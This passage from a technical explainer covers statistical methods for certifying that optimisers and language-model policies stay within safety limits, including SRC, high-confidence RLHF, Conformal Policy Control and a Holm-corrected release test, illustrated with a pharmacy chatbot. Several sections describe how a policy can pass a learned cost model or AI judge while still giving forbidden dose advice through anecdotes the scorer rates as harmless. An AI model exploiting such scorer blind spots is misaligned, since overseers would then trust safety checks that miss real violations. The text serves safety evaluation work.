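Thind and colleagues tested a 90% margin on simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. The margin covered 89% to 94% of random designs but hardly reduced the share of returned designs that broke the true constraint.

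| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with a 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

A separate test on the first two problems measured how often the margin covered the approximation's error for the designs the solver returned. Coverage was below 90% in 26 of 30 runs and only 17% in the worst run. For random designs equally close to the boundary, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher in almost every run, so most of the lost coverage came from the solver's choice among designs near the boundary.

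With one type of approximation, enlarging the safety margin by raising the nominal coverage to 99% protected the returned designs but made them 20% to 26% worse on the solver's objective. With a neural network, coverage still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

### Testing what the optimiser returns

Selected-Risk Calibration (SRC), the method that Thind and colleagues propose, counts violations among the designs that the solver actually returns:

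1. The engineer prepares several forms of margin and adjusts their sizes on one set of tasks until they all sacrifice the same amount of the solver's objective.
2. On a second set, the engineer picks the form with the fewest violations and locks it.
3. The solver works through n new tasks with the locked margin, and a simulator checks the true constraint for every design.
4. The engineer certifies the margin if there are so few violations that a true rate above the target would rarely produce them.

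In the main study, n was 300 and the target was 12%. The team divided a 5% risk of error among 40 margins, so a margin could have at most 19 violations (6.3%) to be certified. By their theorem, there is at most a 5% chance that any certified margin has a true violation rate above 12%. They rechecked 30 of the margins on 200 new tasks each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5.0%, and the 8 rejected ones had rates of 13% to 20%. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, of which only 300 were for the final test.

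None of these experiments involved a language model, but the theorem only requires a fixed procedure whose outputs someone can check, and a finished policy is one. The customer's question corresponds to the task, and the policy's reply corresponds to the returned design. The pharmacy could train policies under judged limits of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, use one set of labelled replies to choose among the policies that are useful enough, and test the chosen policy on another set. This would certify only that policy. Certifying the training method, so that the guarantee also covered future runs, would mean treating each training run as one trial and carrying out hundreds of runs.

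Some conditions would be harder to meet than in engineering. The test questions have to be a random sample of what customers will ask, and the test relies on people's labels, which can be wrong, instead of simulator results.

### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a final test into constrained training:

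1. The developer divides the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Training uses a stricter constraint than the developer needs: average cost + k × standard deviation ≤ d. The factor k shrinks as the training batches and the safety-test set grow.
3. The finished policy answers the safety-test prompts, and the cost model scores its replies.
4. The method returns the policy if c̄ + t · s/√n ≤ d. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

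In the last step, c̄ is the average cost of the n test replies, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the limit is 0, c̄ is −0.2, s is 5 and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, the policy passes with 4,000 test prompts, where the margin is 0.10, but fails with 400, where the margin is 0.32.

According to the theorem, the probability that the method returns a policy with an average cost above d is at most δ, the risk the developer chose. This holds if the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable assumption for large samples, and if the prompts after release resemble those in the test. In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 10%, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every policy also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the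 test would reject one that exceeded the limit.

Like the theorem about a fixed penalty, this one bounds the learned cost model's score. So a policy that breaks the rule only through anecdotes that the cost model scores as harmless would pass at any sample size.

The cost limit has no fixed meaning in Chittepu and colleagues' work, so a limit of 0 does not mark the line between harmless and harmful replies. They trained their cost model only on rankings and left out the safe-or-unsafe labels that Safe RLHF adds. Rankings depend only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well.

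On 100 new prompts, GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, found the high-confidence policy's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it does not test the guarantee.

For the guarantee to cover true violations, people have to label the replies used in the safety test. Training a second cost model on separate labels and using it only for that test is not enough in general. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that false gains can occur even when a model is accurate and calibrated, and even when the evaluation model is trained on held-out data.

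### Limiting how far the policy can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that the developer already trusts. Their method caps how much more likely the new policy can make any reply:

π_b(y|x) ∝ min[π_new(y|x), b · π_safe(y|x)]

A small cap b reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged. To produce a reply, the system can draw one from the safe policy, accept it with probability min[1, π_new/(b · π_safe)], and draw again if the reply is rejected.

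Suppose the pharmacy's safe policy gives forbidden advice in 1% of replies, always through anecdotes, and the new policy does so in 10%. All other replies are careful. With b = 1.84, the weights are 0.90 for careful replies and 1.84 × 0.01 = 0.0184 for anecdotes, so the capped policy breaks the rule in 0.0184 / 0.9184 = 2.0% of its replies.

The developer can choose b using only human labels of the safe policy's replies. Each label's weight is the capped policy's probability of giving that reply divided by the safe policy's. The method raises b from a low value and stops before the weighted violation rate exceeds the tolerance. As a precaution, it also counts one imaginary violation with the largest possible weight. If people find 10 violations among 1,000 replies from the safe policy, this precaution lowers the cap in the example from 1.84 to 1.67.

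This calculation doesn't use the judge, so the judge's failure to detect some violations doesn't affect the bound. Training may have made those violations more common, but the cap still limits how often they appear.

The theorem bounds the average violation rate by

d + max(d, 1 − d) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, relative to its size, when one labelled example replaces another. If d = 2% and ε = 1%, the bound is 3%. The safe policy has to meet the tolerance to begin with, and the mix of prompts must stay the same. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labels, so an unlucky set can produce a policy that exceeds it. Calculating the exact weights takes too long in practice, and Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

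They tested policy control on choosing training data for three prediction tasks and on a 14-million-parameter language model that proposed short sequences in a simulation of molecule design. More than 80% of the proposed sequences broke the simulation's rules without a cap, but the share stayed close to the chosen tolerance with one. Loose tolerances also improved the best designs slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. They tested a related method, which removes doubtful claims from finished text, on medical answers.

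Long replies would be harder to handle. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the new policy, the whole reply is about 17,000 times more likely. A cap near 2 would then affect most replies that training had encouraged, and the pharmacy would get something close to its old policy.

### When certification fails

A developer can also leave the policy alone and withhold risky replies. *Conformal risk control* uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off on a confidence score, so that replies above the cut-off meet an error target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many replies any such method must withhold. Let v be the violation rate before filtering and A the share of replies withheld. At most a share d of the sent replies may be violations, and at best all the withheld ones are, so

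v ≤ d(1 − A) + A, which gives A ≥ (v − d)/(1 − d)

In the earlier KL example, the trained policy broke the rule in 10.6% of its replies to a question about doses. Reducing that rate to 2% would require withholding at least 8.8% of all those replies, even with a score that identified violations perfectly. With the judge's verdicts as the score, the rate could not fall below the 7.6% calculated earlier.

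Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. He compared three statistical bounds, which certified only 51, 72 and 80 of the combinations at targets of up to 20%. In most of the uncertified combinations, the model's error rate was too far above the target. The certified combinations all met their targets on test data from the same dataset.

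When the cut-off came from one dataset and the questions from another, error rates exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cut-off during use did not reduce that number. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers stayed within the target in all 16, by withholding answers whenever it could not certify them. Kotte proves that if the questions can change without restriction, no method that receives labels only for the answers it sends can guarantee the target, unless it sends nothing. For the pharmacy, this means labelling some replies that customers never receive.

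*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) extends such control to a model that is still learning. An 8-billion-parameter medical model answered exam questions while its training continued. Its running error rate never crossed the target in 20 repetitions at each of three targets, but these ranged from 20% to 30%, far looser than the pharmacy's. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets cut-offs for several ranked limits at once. Its safety scores came from an AI judge, so its guarantee applies to the judge's scores and not to true violations.

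| Guarantee | What is random | What it bounds | Whose labels count | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained selection | People or machines sampled | Chance that a chosen option exceeds the budget | Recorded or simulated costs | Biased cost estimates |
| Selected-Risk Calibration | Tasks | Share of returned designs that break the constraint | The simulator's | A new solver or mix of tasks |
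| High-confidence RLHF | Test prompts and replies | Average cost | The learned cost model's | New prompts; for true violations, blind spots |
| Conformal Policy Control | Safe policy's labelled replies, new prompts and replies | Average violation rate | Whoever labels the safe policy's replies | An unsafe starting policy or new prompts |
| Conformal risk control (Kotte) | Labelled examples | Error rate among answers sent | The answer key's | New kinds of question |
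| *MultiRisk* | Labelled prompts and replies | Average cost for each limit | The AI judge's | New prompts; for true violations, blind spots |

### The release test

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, provide a template for testing several language-model policies at once. Their method certifies a score that at least 90% of a policy's replies reach, and releases nothing if no policy qualifies. With 24 candidates and 500 repeated trials, the certified score was valid for the selected policy 96.4% of the time, against a promised 95%. The scores came from a jury of AI models, so the guarantee covers the jury's opinion. The pharmacy can use the same steps with people's labels:

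1. **Fix the candidates.** Each one includes the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filter or standard refusal that customers would see.
2. **Fix the rules.** Before anyone sees a label, the pharmacy sets the limit, the number of labels and the accepted risk of a wrong release, here 2%, 1,000 per candidate and 5%.
3. **Label new replies.** Every candidate answers a random sample of customers' questions that played no part in training, judge repair or earlier tests.
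4. **Test each candidate.** The p-value is the probability of seeing so few violations if the true rate were exactly 2%.
5. **Correct for the number of candidates.** Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
6. **Release the most useful candidate that passed.** If none passed, the pharmacy keeps its old system.

| Candidate | Violations in 1,000 | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
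|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.07% | 1.00% | Pass |
| B | 10 | 1.02% | 1.25% | Pass |
| C | 11 | 2.04% | 1.67% | Fail |
| D | 14 | 10.3% | Not reached | Fail |
| E | 16 | 21.8% | Not reached | Fail |

All five measured rates are below 2%, but only A and B pass. B would also have failed under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 1%.

Testing five candidates takes 5,000 labels, or about 167 hours at two minutes each. The pharmacy could instead use its older labels to choose the most promising candidate and test only that one, as SRC does. A single candidate passes with up to 12 violations in 1,000, but if it fails, the pharmacy has no other tested candidate to use.

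Training should aim for a true violation rate well below the release limit, so that the model is likely to pass the test. A single candidate with a true rate of 1.5% passes only about 27% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% passes about 79% of the time.

Passing the test on all questions together does not certify a candidate for dose questions alone. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents' use of tools. Its method could certify a 1% limit for all high-risk roles together, but not for the credentials role on its own. If the pharmacy also sets a limit for its separate sample of dose questions, a candidate has to pass both tests. The second test needs no further correction if the pharmacy uses the larger of each candidate's two p-values in Holm's method.

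After a failure, the pharmacy may retrain and try again, but each attempt needs new labels and a share of the accepted risk. If each attempt had a 5% risk and every policy were exactly at the limit, ten attempts would produce a wrong release 40% of the time. Allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later attempt keeps the total below 5%.

The pharmacy has to repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its settings. It also has to repeat the test after changing the judge if it uses the new judge to filter replies or retrain the policy. Thind and colleagues show that when customers bring a different mix of tasks, the certified limit rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If 3% of customers' questions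 are of a kind that the sample never included, a certified limit of 2% rises to 5%.
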